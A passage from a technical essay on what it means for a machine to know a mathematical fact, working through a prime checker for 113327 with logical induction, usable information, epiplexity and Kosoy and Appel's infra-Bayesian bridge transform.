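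Christiano runs into the difficulty himself with a program that makes predictions by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, one could ascribe extensive beliefs about them to the program, but somebody has to work out what Alice is doing from the positions of the atoms. If that counts as hard work, the program has no beliefs about her. Christiano assumes that some reasonable procedure does ascribe such beliefs, and he hopes the overseer could match them by searching for hypotheses that connect atoms with people.

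One critic, who had argued that one cannot in general deduce an agent's preferences from its outputs, thought the same was true of beliefs, so that whoever interprets C decides what it believes. The dominance condition partly answers this by allowing many interpretations at once, but somebody still has to decide which ones to allow. If the list is too short, the overseer may miss something that C has worked out. If it includes procedures that factor large numbers, the overseer has to be able to factor them too, and Christiano wants an overseer only slightly more powerful than C.

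## Measuring information for a reasoner who cannot compute everything

The evaluator who compares an overseer with C can learn from C only if she has not already done the arithmetic. We can build this kind of ignorance into the measure of information. Whether 113327 is prime has the same answer in every possible situation, but someone who has not tried dividing it doesn't know what that answer is. If she gives each answer a probability, the fact has some entropy for her, and C's output can reduce that entropy.

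### Uncertainty about calculations

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways that someone who knows which algorithm a computer runs can be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see. Or she may know everything about the set-up but not have had time to work out the result, for example if the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. She needs a new observation to learn how the coin landed, but she can find the digit by calculation alone. Uncertainty about the digit is called logical uncertainty.

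Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a computation. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, since mathematicians count an implication as true whenever its second half is true. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, make the same point about programs. The standard axioms of arithmetic can prove the output of any program that eventually stops, so probabilities that respect all the logical consequences of those axioms must give that output a probability of 1. C stops after at most 67 divisions, so its output on 113327 would be as certain as the number's primality.

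A limited reasoner has to break the rule for implications she has not yet noticed. It is harder to say what probabilities she should use in the meantime.

### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow process proves one theorem after another. Traders buy and sell at these prices. They can use any strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

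Suppose no fast method predicts the late digits of π, and the reasoner always charges 5 cents for a share in "the nth digit is a 7". About a tenth of these sentences are true, so a trader who keeps buying small amounts, and waits for proofs to settle earlier purchases, gains about 5 cents a share on average. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 5 cents. Its prices for late digits must approach 10 cents.

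Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices. For any trader, there are prices at which that trader does not want to trade. Each day, the algorithm combines more traders into a single one and finds prices at which the combined trader does not want to trade. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out when somebody proved the sentence, prices would measure whether the sentence is provable rather than whether it is true. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares in every world that simple logic does not rule out, given the theorems proved so far. A sentence that nobody can prove can therefore keep a price above zero.

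Logical induction shows that sensible probabilities for undecided mathematics are possible, but it does little to determine the probability that 113327 is prime. Its guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. One can change the prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor, so the definition allows any price for "113327 is prime" on a given day. The prices of sentences of the form "n is prime" would not settle at the proportion of primes either. Trial division takes fewer than n steps, so on day n a trader has time to check n and would profit from any price that stayed far from the truth. The proportion of primes is a good estimate only for a reasoner with too little time to check n.

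### A reasoner who has not divided yet

Near a large number n, about one whole number in ln n is prime. Since ln 113327 is about 11.64, about 8.6% of whole numbers of this size are prime. All of these are odd, so the proportion among odd numbers is about 17.2%. A reasoner who has noticed only that 113327 is odd can use this as her probability that it is prime, which leaves her with an uncertainty of

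−0.172 log₂ 0.172 − 0.828 log₂ 0.828 ≈ 0.662 bits.

She has a checker that is right 99% of the time, whether the number is prime or composite. It outputs 1 with probability 0.172 × 0.99 + 0.828 × 0.01, or about 0.178. When it does, her probability that 113327 is prime becomes

0.172 × 0.99 / 0.178 ≈ 0.95.

If it outputs 0, her probability falls to about 0.2%. Her average remaining uncertainty is about 0.066 bits, so the checker carries about 0.60 bits of information for her.

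Suppose that before using the checker she divides 113327 by each of the 25 primes below 100 and finds no factor. Only about 12% of whole numbers would pass this test, and 8.6% are prime, so her probability rises to about 71%. This is closer to the truth, but her uncertainty also rises, to 0.86 bits, and the checker now carries 0.79 bits for her. After she has tried the other 42 primes, she is certain, and the checker carries 0 bits.

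Her probabilities distinguish the checker from a rock, which carries 0 bits for her at every stage. They also distinguish it from a program whose author stored a 1 after tossing a coin, if she knows about the coin. She doesn't have to suppose that any particular prime is a factor, and she considers only one number. But the information changes as she works, even though the checker stays the same.

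### A standard reasoner

When someone in the room finished a long division, the amount she could learn from the checker fell to 0, but it would be very odd to say that the checker stopped knowing that 113327 is prime. The figure of 0.60 bits also depends on her opinion of the checker. If she wrongly believed that a broken device was right 99% of the time, she would calculate that it also carried 0.60 bits.

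One reply is to measure what every system knows relative to the same standard reasoner, regardless of what the people around it have worked out. If the standard reasoner knows only that the number is odd and what proportion of odd numbers are prime, the checker always has its 0.60 bits. *Towards formalizing universality* considers judging an overseer in a similar way, from an "impoverished" perspective that lacks some of our knowledge. Christiano thinks this is probably acceptable but sees a risk of begging the question, because we would have to decide whether the impoverished perspective is good enough to rely on.

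A definition of knowledge would need the standard reasoner to be ignorant of the facts in question yet able to tell which machines are reliable about them, and these requirements conflict. To credit a pocket calculator with knowing that 1 + 1 = 2, she must be unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2, and it is hard to see how anyone that unsure could work out how reliable the calculator is. If she can do simple sums, every calculator and every rock has 0 bits of information about them.

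The conflict is worse when a machine's function is hard to recognise. Suppose a programmer has disguised a prime checker in thousands of lines of tangled code. A reasoner of modest ability won't recognise it and will assign it 0 bits, although this is the sort of machine that Flint most wants to detect. A reasoner who can untangle the code can also divide 113327 by 67 primes, and so work out for herself whether it is prime. It wouldn't help to forbid her to do the division while letting her study the machine for as long as she likes, because studying the machine includes following how it performs that same division when someone types in 113327.

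We would also have to specify what she has noticed about the number. If she sees from its last digit that neither 2 nor 5 divides it, her probability should be about 21% instead of 17%. This is like choosing which questions to include in a test. We could also use a set of probabilities instead of a single one, as infra-Bayesian physicalism does.

### The length of the shortest program

The measure that Chloe Thompson proposed in her comment on Flint's first essay needs neither probabilities nor a reasoner. If K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|r) the length when the program can read the record r, the information that r has about x is

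K(x) − K(x|r).

Algorithmic mutual information measures how much a record shortens the shortest program that outputs a fact. It works for the position of an object in a shipping container if the position is a long, patternless string of digits, because a program without the record has to contain the whole string, while a program with the record can copy the string from it.

The measure fails for facts that a short program can compute. There are 499,999 odd numbers from 3 to 999,999, but fewer than a hundred characters of Python will print whether each one is prime, so K(x) for the whole list of answers is below 800 bits. The difference K(x) − K(x|r) can't be larger than K(x), so a book that contains the complete list has less than 800 bits of information about it, even if the calculations took years. For 113327 alone, the answer is one word, and a program that prints "prime" is about as short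 as a program can be. Changing the programming language can change program lengths by a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long strings but could easily exceed K(x) for an answer this short.

Thompson had hoped that the measure would reflect how usable a record is, so that the go-kart's sensor readings would score lower than a map. She soon withdrew this claim after realising she had confused a program's length with the time and memory it needs, which are very different for factoring. She had also suggested averaging the measure over many cases, so that a dot that matches an object's position by luck would not count. She then found that the average is close to ordinary mutual information, which Flint had already rejected.

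### Limiting what a reader can compute

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the reader's computing power directly. They choose a set V of predictors. Each predictor reads a record, or reads nothing, and gives probabilities for the possible answers to F. It pays the same penalty as someone betting on primes, −log₂ q bits for giving the correct answer a probability of q. Let H_V(F|S) be the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve by reading S, and H_V(F|∅) the lowest it can achieve by reading nothing. The usable information that S has about F is

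I_V(S→F) = H_V(F|∅) − H_V(F|S).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only predictors that a computer can run quickly, usable information may be much lower. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, if the key is public and we ignore the computation needed to break the code. Its usable information is close to 0 until someone decrypts it. Xu and colleagues describe this increase as creating information through computation, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. That seems the better description, since decryption doesn't change the mutual information.

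Usable information does credit a computer for factoring a number. Suppose someone picks two very large primes at random and gives the computer their product, N, and V contains only predictors that run in under a second. As far as anyone knows, no such predictor can find the primes from N. Once the computer has written the primes into its memory, a predictor only has to read them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a version of the measure that fits this case exactly, the information in one variable that is usable beyond what another already provides. If M is the result of the factoring, the gain is

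H_V(F|N) − H_V(F|N,M).

With no limit on V, this is 0. With a one-second limit, it is large.

The gain from factoring can disappear when there are few possible products. Multiplying pairs of the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 gives only six products, so a table with six entries is enough to look up the factors of each. If V contains a predictor with this table built in, factoring adds no usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying weakness, which is that usable information limits how long a predictor may run but not how long it would take to find that predictor.

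Because of this weakness, the measure fails for constant facts. Xu and colleagues require that a reader always be free to ignore the record. So if some predictor in V is certain that 113327 is prime after reading C's output, V must also contain a predictor that is certain of it without reading anything. Since the number is always prime, the second predictor's penalty is 0, and C's output therefore provides no usable information. Limiting the predictors' computing power can't prevent this, because saying "prime" every time takes no computing power.

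*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information that applies to a single case. We find the predictors that do best over an ensemble, then compare their penalties on that case. Suppose the ensemble consists of odd numbers about the size of 113327, and the predictors see at most the output of the 99% checker, not the number itself. The best predictor without the output gives "prime" a probability of 17.2%, and the best predictor with the output 1 gives it 95.4%. The output therefore carries log₂(0.954/0.172), or about 2.5 bits, about 113327. If the checker had wrongly output 0, the result would have been about −6.4 bits, because the predictor would have done better by ignoring the output. Unlike mutual information, this measure gives a separate result for each case, but we still have to choose an ensemble of questions.

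### Charging for the predictor as well

Finzi and colleagues begin with a problem like the prime checker's, but on a much larger scale. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. It used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both short. Everything it discovered about chess follows from the rules, so by the older measures it learned almost nothing, even though the resulting network is large.

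Their solution is to add the length of the predictor to its penalty. For data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its average penalty on the data. The program must run within the time limit. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The average penalty of that program is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

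Flint asked one of his commenters why a string that describes the deepest laws of physics gives power to an agent who receives it, when that string and a random one might both require long programs. Epiplexity partly answers this question by separating structure from randomness. For example, a secure random number generator turns a short random seed into a long string. To an observer limited to polynomial time, that string has entropy close to its full length and almost no epiplexity.

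In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted everything, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity low. Under rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide, the models kept improving as they trained, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much they could learn.

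The order in which an observer sees the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues give the example of two primes and their product, where the product is easy to predict from the primes but the primes are hard to predict from the product. Mutual information is the same in both directions. A computer that factors the product therefore removes uncertainty that a time-limited observer couldn't have removed, and this counts as a gain under time-bounded entropy.

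Their definitions can also take a fixed string as given, such as the contents of a memory, so they can apply to a single published RSA product with no ensemble. Let X be the product's two prime factors. If the memory contains only the product, no known program that finds the primes is both short and fast enough, so the best program has to include a good part of their digits. If the memory contains the primes, a very short program can copy them. The combined total is much lower in the second case, so finding the factors counts as progress even though they never vary.

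This works only if the answer is long. "Is 113327 prime?" has a one-word answer, and a program that prints "prime" is at least as short as one that reads the word from C's output. Asking instead for the remainders from all 67 divisions doesn't help, because a short program can compute them in a fraction of a second.

A machine that has built a model of a street also does better on this comparison than one that has only stored video of it. A short program can use the model to predict quickly what will happen next, but if it had only the video, it would first have to build the model and might not have time. Nobody has applied epiplexity to a single fact in a machine's memory. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks on large datasets, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that their methods don't provide a way to measure it with little compute for each small batch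 of data.

### Whose ignorance counts

If a measure of information limits computation, someone has to set the limit. For a single number, the limit has to be a number of steps or seconds, because "polynomial time" only describes how running time grows as numbers get longer. The choice of limit determines what an observer can know. For example, an observer may be unable to tell in a microsecond whether 113327 is prime, but can easily check in a second.

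Raising the limit on computing power can also reduce the structure an observer finds. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that worked through the steps one at a time. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and they had to learn how the moving patterns behave. Above a certain amount, the step-by-step models did better and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because these models needed only the simple rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives a similar example with a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices may have to learn how panics spread between markets, but if it also has the simulator's code, it may have almost nothing left to learn.

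*Financial Epiplexity* measures the ignorance of the model being trained, which makes sense for choosing training data. For Flint's purpose, the natural choice is the machine under examination, and the limit would be what the rest of the machine can compute from a record before it has to act. Suppose the robot has one second to open the door marked with the smaller prime. If its processor needs an hour to factor the stored product, the robot doesn't know which door to open, but a robot with a fast enough processor does. If the machine has encrypted the answer and holds the key, the answer counts as usable even if no outsider can read it. With this limit, an observer's long division no longer affects what the checker knows.

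To apply this, we would have to divide the machine into a record and a reader and work out what the reader could compute, which raises Garrabrant's problem with the word "could" again. Usable information would still not handle constant facts, since the machine could output "prime" without reading anything.

Even where the measure works, it treats an answer that a machine can compute quickly much like one the machine has already found. A modern processor can test any six-digit number in far less than a second, so whether C had run yet would make almost no difference to the measure. That may suit someone who wants to predict what a vacuum cleaner will do, but it also implies that duck_master, holding a calculator, knew the product of 384,384 and 20,201 before pressing a key.

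## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: when the physical world depends on a computation's result

Usable information barely distinguishes C before it runs from C after it runs, but a framework from agent foundations separates the two cases. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), the physical universe runs a computation, roughly, if the universe would have looked different had the computation given a different result.

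"Infra-Bayesian physicalism" aims to give a theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world, rather than a definition of knowledge. Most theories of ideal agents describe the world through the agent's own observations, which can make absurd hypotheses look simple. Suppose somebody throws a towel over a robot's camera, so that every pixel goes black. This event is very simple to describe in terms of pixels, so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black is hardly more complicated than the hypothesis that they stay the same. In terms of particles and fields, the towel and the camera are complicated objects with no special importance, and the hypothesis that the laws change looks absurd.

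Kosoy and Appel therefore start with a description of physics and have the agent look for itself in it. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with "red room" as the input, and asks whether the world would look different if the program's output were "lift the left hand" instead of "lift the right hand". If it would, the universe runs the program on that input, so the agent will see a red room. We can ask the same question about C and the input 113327.

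### Lists of results and states of the world

Let Γ be the set of all conceivable lists that give one result for every computation we are considering. One list might include "7 × 9 = 63" and "113327 is prime", and another "7 × 9 = 42" and "113327 is composite". At most one list is entirely correct. The others belong to Γ because someone who has not done the calculations can't rule them out. Each list also gives a result for programs that never stop, which does no harm because nothing physical could ever contradict that result.

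Let Φ be the set of possible physical states. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, and a state can be anything from the position of one switch to the whole history of the universe.

The third ingredient is α, the subset of Γ that contains every list compatible with a given physical history. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), by Marcus Ogren, explains α with the example of 7 × 9. If every list in α gives the result 63, the history instantiates the computation, meaning that the computation happens somewhere in it. If one list in α gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the history can depend on which of them is right. In such a history, nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out mentally, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

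### Uncertainty without probabilities

Kosoy and Appel represent the joint belief about Γ and Φ as a set of probability distributions over pairs (γ, φ), where γ is a list of results and φ is a physical state. An ordinary Bayesian would use a single distribution. The agent judges each option by its worst expected outcome across the distributions in the set. This approach, called infra-Bayesianism, is meant for agents that can't describe their surroundings completely, which includes every agent inside the universe.

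In the interview with Filan, Kosoy discusses an agent that sees a 0 or a 1 every day. The bits on even days follow a pattern, but the agent has no idea what happens on odd days. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the agent has no particular probability for an outcome. Suppose a Bayesian agent treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, but two-thirds of them are actually 0. This mistake can prevent it from ever learning the pattern on even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can allow for every possible distribution of the odd bits and still learn the even ones.

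We can treat the primality of 113327 in the same way. Let Γ contain only two answers, "prime" and "composite", and suppose a machine runs C and switches a lamp on if the output is 1. The states in Φ are "on" and "off". The joint belief contains the distribution that assigns probability 1 to (prime, on), the one that assigns probability 1 to (composite, off), and every mixture of the two. Every distribution in it assigns probability 0 to (composite, on).

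To see what would happen if 113327 were composite, we keep only the distributions that give "prime" a probability of 0. The lamp is off in all of them. "Composite" is just an entry in a list of possible results, and it implies something else only if the joint belief includes the connection. So we don't have to decide which step of arithmetic to give up, or whether 7 would then divide every number.

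### The bridge transform

The *bridge transform* turns a joint belief about results and physical states into a belief about which sets α are possible. In the simplest case, where the joint belief allows certain pairs and excludes others, the transform allows a triple (γ, α, φ) if

- γ is in α, and
- the joint belief allows (γ′, φ) for every γ′ in α.

The second condition means that we can replace the answer with any other answer in α, leave the physical world as it is, and still have a situation that the joint belief allows.

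Suppose the lamp is on. If α contained both answers, we could replace "prime" with "composite" while the lamp stayed on. The joint belief excludes (composite, on), so α can contain only "prime", and the lamp's state instantiates the answer. Now suppose the bulb is broken, so the lamp is off whatever C outputs. The joint belief allows both (prime, off) and (composite, off), so α can contain both answers. If the world consists only of the lamp, nothing in it has to depend on whether 113327 is prime.

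With probabilities, the test applies to a distribution over triples. We take a rule that replaces some answers with others, apply it to every triple, discard the probability of any triple whose new answer is not in its α, and then ignore α. What remains must belong to the joint belief for every such rule. The remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1, so Kosoy and Appel let joint beliefs include lists of probabilities that do.

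The results for several lamps are as follows:

| Lamp | If 113327 is prime | If it is composite | Can α contain both answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows C | On | Off | No |
| Shows the opposite of C | Off | On | No |
| Has a broken bulb | Off | Off | Yes |
| Follows C or shows the opposite, depending on a coin toss | On half the time | On half the time | Yes |
| Follows C but errs 10% of the time | On 90% of the time | On 10% of the time | With a probability of at most 0.2 |

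The last figure comes from a theorem by Kosoy and Appel. For a computation with two possible results, the greatest probability that it is not instantiated equals the overlap between the distributions over physical states under each result. For the lamp that errs, "on" and "off" each have a probability of at least 0.1 under either answer, so the overlap is 0.2.

A more detailed description of the world can reduce the overlap. Suppose a loose wire reverses the lamp 10% of the time, and Φ includes the state of the wire. "On with the wire sound" is possible only if the number is prime, and "on with the wire loose" only if it is composite, so the overlap is 0. The lamp alone leaves both answers open, but the lamp and the wire together settle which is right. Suppose instead that the lamp freezes 20% of the time and shows "on" or "off" at random. Including its internal state in Φ does not change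 the overlap, because a frozen lamp behaves the same way whether the number is prime or composite. The bridge transform therefore distinguishes the two faults once Φ is detailed enough.

### Sixty-seven divisions

Each member of Γ can list the results of all 67 divisions that C might need, instead of giving a single answer. The list has one entry, "yes" or "no", for each prime below 337. C's output doesn't need its own entry because it follows from the others, and Kosoy and Appel show that leaving out such dependent results doesn't change the transform.

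If the lamp follows C and is on, α contains only the list of 67 "no" entries. If it had been off, α could have contained all the other lists. Each of those lists implies that 113327 is composite, but no factor is common to all of them. This seems right, because someone who saw that the lamp was off would learn that the number had a factor without learning which.

The version of C that tries only the 25 primes below 100 also switches the lamp on for 113327, but α can then contain all 2⁴² lists with "no" for those 25 primes. One of these lists makes 113327 prime and the others give it a factor above 100, so the lamp does not instantiate the answer, even though the program's output is correct. If the program had found a factor, every list in α would have made the number composite. This version can therefore instantiate the fact that a number of this size is composite, but not that it is prime.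 In the program whose author stored a 1 after tossing a coin, the lamp is on whatever the divisions give, so α can contain all 2⁶⁷ lists.

We were looking for these results when we tried to suppose that 113327 was composite, and the bridge transform gives them without requiring us to choose a factor.

### Why a single probability distribution fails

A reader asked whether ordinary probabilities would work as well. Kosoy replied that they would not, because applying the bridge transform to Bayesian hypotheses gives the result that, "more or less, all programs are always running".

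The lamp with the broken bulb shows why. Suppose nobody has tested 113327, and the joint belief is a single distribution that assigns probability 0.172 to 113327 being prime and 0.828 to it being composite. Let w be the probability that α contains both answers, a the probability that it contains only "prime", and b the probability that it contains only "composite". These are the only possibilities, so w + a + b = 1.

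First replace every answer with "prime" and discard the cases where "prime" is not in α. The remaining probability of "prime" is w + a. The result must belong to the joint belief, so w + a can be at most 0.172. Replacing every answer with "composite" shows in the same way that w + b can be at most 0.828. Adding the two gives

2w + a + b ≤ 1.

Since w + a + b is already 1, w must be 0. So α always contains exactly one answer, and the computation counts as instantiated, although the bulb is broken and no machine has done a single division. (Some of the lists of probabilities that add up to less than 1 do give weight to an α with both answers, which may be one reason for Kosoy's "more or less".)

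The same calculation works for a range of probabilities. If the joint belief allows any probability of "prime" between 0.1 and 0.3, then w + a can be at most 0.3 and w + b at most 0.9, so w can be at most 0.2. In general, the probability that nothing instantiates the answer can't exceed the width of the range. It can reach 1 only if the joint belief allows every probability from 0 to 1, which is why Kosoy requires uncertainty without probabilities.

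The extreme case is certainty about the result. Kosoy remarks that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes. If someone is sure that the sum is 4, her joint belief includes no other result, so α can't include one either, whatever the physical world is like. The problem of constant facts therefore returns for anyone who has already proved that 113327 is prime. She would have to treat the answer as uncertain again before she could use the transform to find out whether C depends on it.

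The requirement also conflicts with using probabilities for unfinished calculations. A reasoner who has noticed only that 113327 is odd can sensibly bet as if it has a 17.2% chance of being prime. But if she puts that figure into her joint belief, she has to conclude that something has computed the answer, which she has no reason to think. She can avoid this by using the figure only for betting and keeping the full range in her joint belief, but then she has two different descriptions of the same ignorance.

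### Why the original version cannot rule a computation out

Even with the full range of probabilities, the transform does not show that a broken lamp leaves the answer uncomputed. The triple (prime, {prime}, off) also passes the test, because its α contains only its own answer, prime. More generally, if the transform allows some α, it also allows every smaller α that still contains γ, so it can show that a computation is running but never that it isn't.

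Kosoy and Appel accept this because any description of the world might leave something out. "The lamp is off" doesn't describe the atoms in the bulb, whose arrangement might depend on whether 113327 is prime. Kosoy told Filan that even a description in terms of quantum fields might omit some finer structure in which unknown computations are running.

An agent in this framework can never exclude that a given computation is running, and it judges every option by the worst case. If it preferred some computation not to run, nothing it did would change the outcome it expected. Its preferences can therefore guide its choices only if more computation is never worse than less, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither experience must be its worst outcome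 and having both its best, so it can't regard the green room as worse than nothing. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome. Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than no world at all.

A more basic difficulty is that a definition of knowledge should let us say that a rock does not know whether 113327 is prime, but the original bridge transform only lets us say that the rock might not know.

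### The conservative bridge transform

Ogren develops a proposal of Kosoy's that removes the monotonicity principle. The *conservative bridge transform* takes the possibilities that the original transform allows and keeps only those in which α is as large as possible. It then adds any others obtained from these by replacing answers with others in the same α, and by mixing. For the broken lamp, it keeps only the cases where α contains both answers. The assumption is that a program is not running unless the joint belief contains some reason why it must be.

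Ogren also states directly when a hypothesis about Γ and α is acceptable. If it allows an answer γ with a set α, then γ must be in α, and the hypothesis must also allow every other member of α with the same set. Suppose Γ = {1, 2, 3}. A hypothesis that allows 1 with α = {1, 2, 3} must also allow 2 and 3 with that α. Another hypothesis may allow 1 with α = {1} and nothing else.

So under an acceptable hypothesis, nobody can be sure of a result that nothing computes. If nothing in the world depends on whether 7 × 9 is 63, an acceptable hypothesis must allow other results. Similarly, someone can be sure that 113327 is prime only under a hypothesis in which something in the world computes the answer, such as a run of C or a person who has done the 67 divisions. This is closer to a principle about knowledge than anything in the original version, because it makes certainty about mathematics depend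 on computation having taken place.

One of Ogren's theorems illustrates the rule. Suppose a machine calculates a digit of π exactly when 113327 is prime. If the world instantiates the digit when the number is prime and not otherwise, it must also instantiate the answer to whether it is prime. This makes sense because something must have determined whether the number is prime before the machine could start or stay idle.

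The revision has a drawback, which Ogren illustrates with two possible answers and one physical state. For someone who knows nothing about the answer, the conservative transform gives an α with both answers and excludes everything else. If she then learns that the first answer is correct, it gives an α with only that answer, which her earlier belief had excluded. New information should narrow the possibilities, but here it adds one. In the broken lamp example, the lamp counts as leaving the answer uncomputed until somebody elsewhere does the division, although nothing about the lamp has changed. The original transform avoids the problem because it never excludes the smaller α. Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the largest sets, and expected this to make it harder for an agent to learn. Kosoy still holds that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently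 learn that it isn't.

### The choice of joint belief

Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations the world instantiates. If a joint belief takes a result for granted, every α agrees on that result, so two people with different beliefs can disagree about which computations the same lamp instantiates. Kosoy and Appel reply that anyone who has learned a result is part of the physical world. Once someone has worked out that 113327 is prime, her brain depends on the answer, so the world does instantiate the computation. Another agent who knew that she reasoned well would have to agree.

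This is a good reply if Φ includes the observer. If Φ contains only the states of a lamp, the observer's certainty still affects the result for the lamp, even though nothing in the lamp corresponds to that certainty. Kosoy and Appel leave the question open. Kosoy told Filan that she expects some theorem to show that physicalist agents in the same universe must come to agree, because none of them privileges its own point of view in its hypotheses.

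Filan also asked whether somebody has to specify by hand which physical situations go with which computations. Kosoy answered that an agent can start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses and includes every kind of connection, then use evidence to narrow them down. But the evidence about a single constant fact never varies. C's lamp and the lamp of the program with the stored answer are both on, and for either lamp, "on if 113327 is prime, otherwise off" and "on in any case" both fit everything anyone will ever see.

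The choice between them would have to depend on simplicity. One short rule describes what C does with every input, and "113327 is composite, but the lamp is on" would be an exception to it. But to know that the rule holds in general, the agent needs either C's code or its results for other numbers, so it would be relying on something like a test with many questions. That may be acceptable, since the other numbers would be evidence about C, not part of the definition. Kosoy thinks a suitable prior is not hard to construct, but the 2021 work does not define one, so we can't yet derive which joint belief is right for C.

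### From the universe to one machine

α is meant to describe a whole universe. If a number theorist proves that 113327 is prime, every list in α agrees on it, but the formalism does not specify whether the knowledge belongs to her, to C or to a rock in orbit. There doesn't have to be a knower, either. By Ogren's account of 7 × 9, a floor with seven rows of nine tiles instantiates the result even in a universe where nobody has learned to count.

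The definition of Φ is loose enough that we can let Φ contain only the possible states of one machine's memory at one time. Using the conservative transform, we can then say that the machine knows a result if every list in α agrees on it. Under this definition, C knows the result after it has run but not before, and a rock does not know it.

This approach also counts a machine as gaining knowledge when it factors a number. Suppose that a computer has stored the number 187, and let Γ contain three conceivable results for its smallest prime factor: 11, 13 and 17. Before the computer factors the number, its memory holds 187 whatever the result is, so α contains all three. Once it has stored the factor, its memory would have been different with a different result, so α contains only 11. Mutual information could not measure this step. But if we widen Φ to include the person who chose 11 and 17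 and multiplied them, and the joint belief connects multiplication with factoring, α contains only 11 even before the computer starts.

The choice of time also matters. Filan's interview describes the members of Φ as timeless histories of the universe. If C runs on Monday and the machine erases its output on Tuesday, the history still contains Monday's run, so every list in α agrees that 113327 is prime. The same is true if C won't run until next year. Neither run would count as knowledge today in any ordinary sense. If Φ instead contains only the memory's contents on Wednesday, α can contain both answers again, provided the erasure left no trace in the states we included.

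Other earlier problems remain besides that of the single machine. If light from the lamp marks the computer's casing and Φ includes those marks, the casing counts as knowing that 113327 is prime. The lamp that shows the opposite of C's output also counts as knowing, because the transform depends on whether the lamp would have been different, not on whether it is right. Like the causal definition, this version measures dependence. It provides a workable way to suppose that the mathematics had been different, but it doesn't specify what a state means or whether the machine can use it.

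It also applies only to computations that finish. A program could search for zeros that violate the Riemann hypothesis and stop when it finds one. If the hypothesis is true, the program never stops, and nothing physical can depend on the result that Γ assigns to it, so no machine could know that result. Checking a written proof does finish, so we could look for knowledge of the hypothesis there instead. But as with the slip that read "997: prime", how the carver worked would determine whether the proof on duck_master's inscribed rock depends on the result of such a check, and we would have to include the carver's method in the joint belief.
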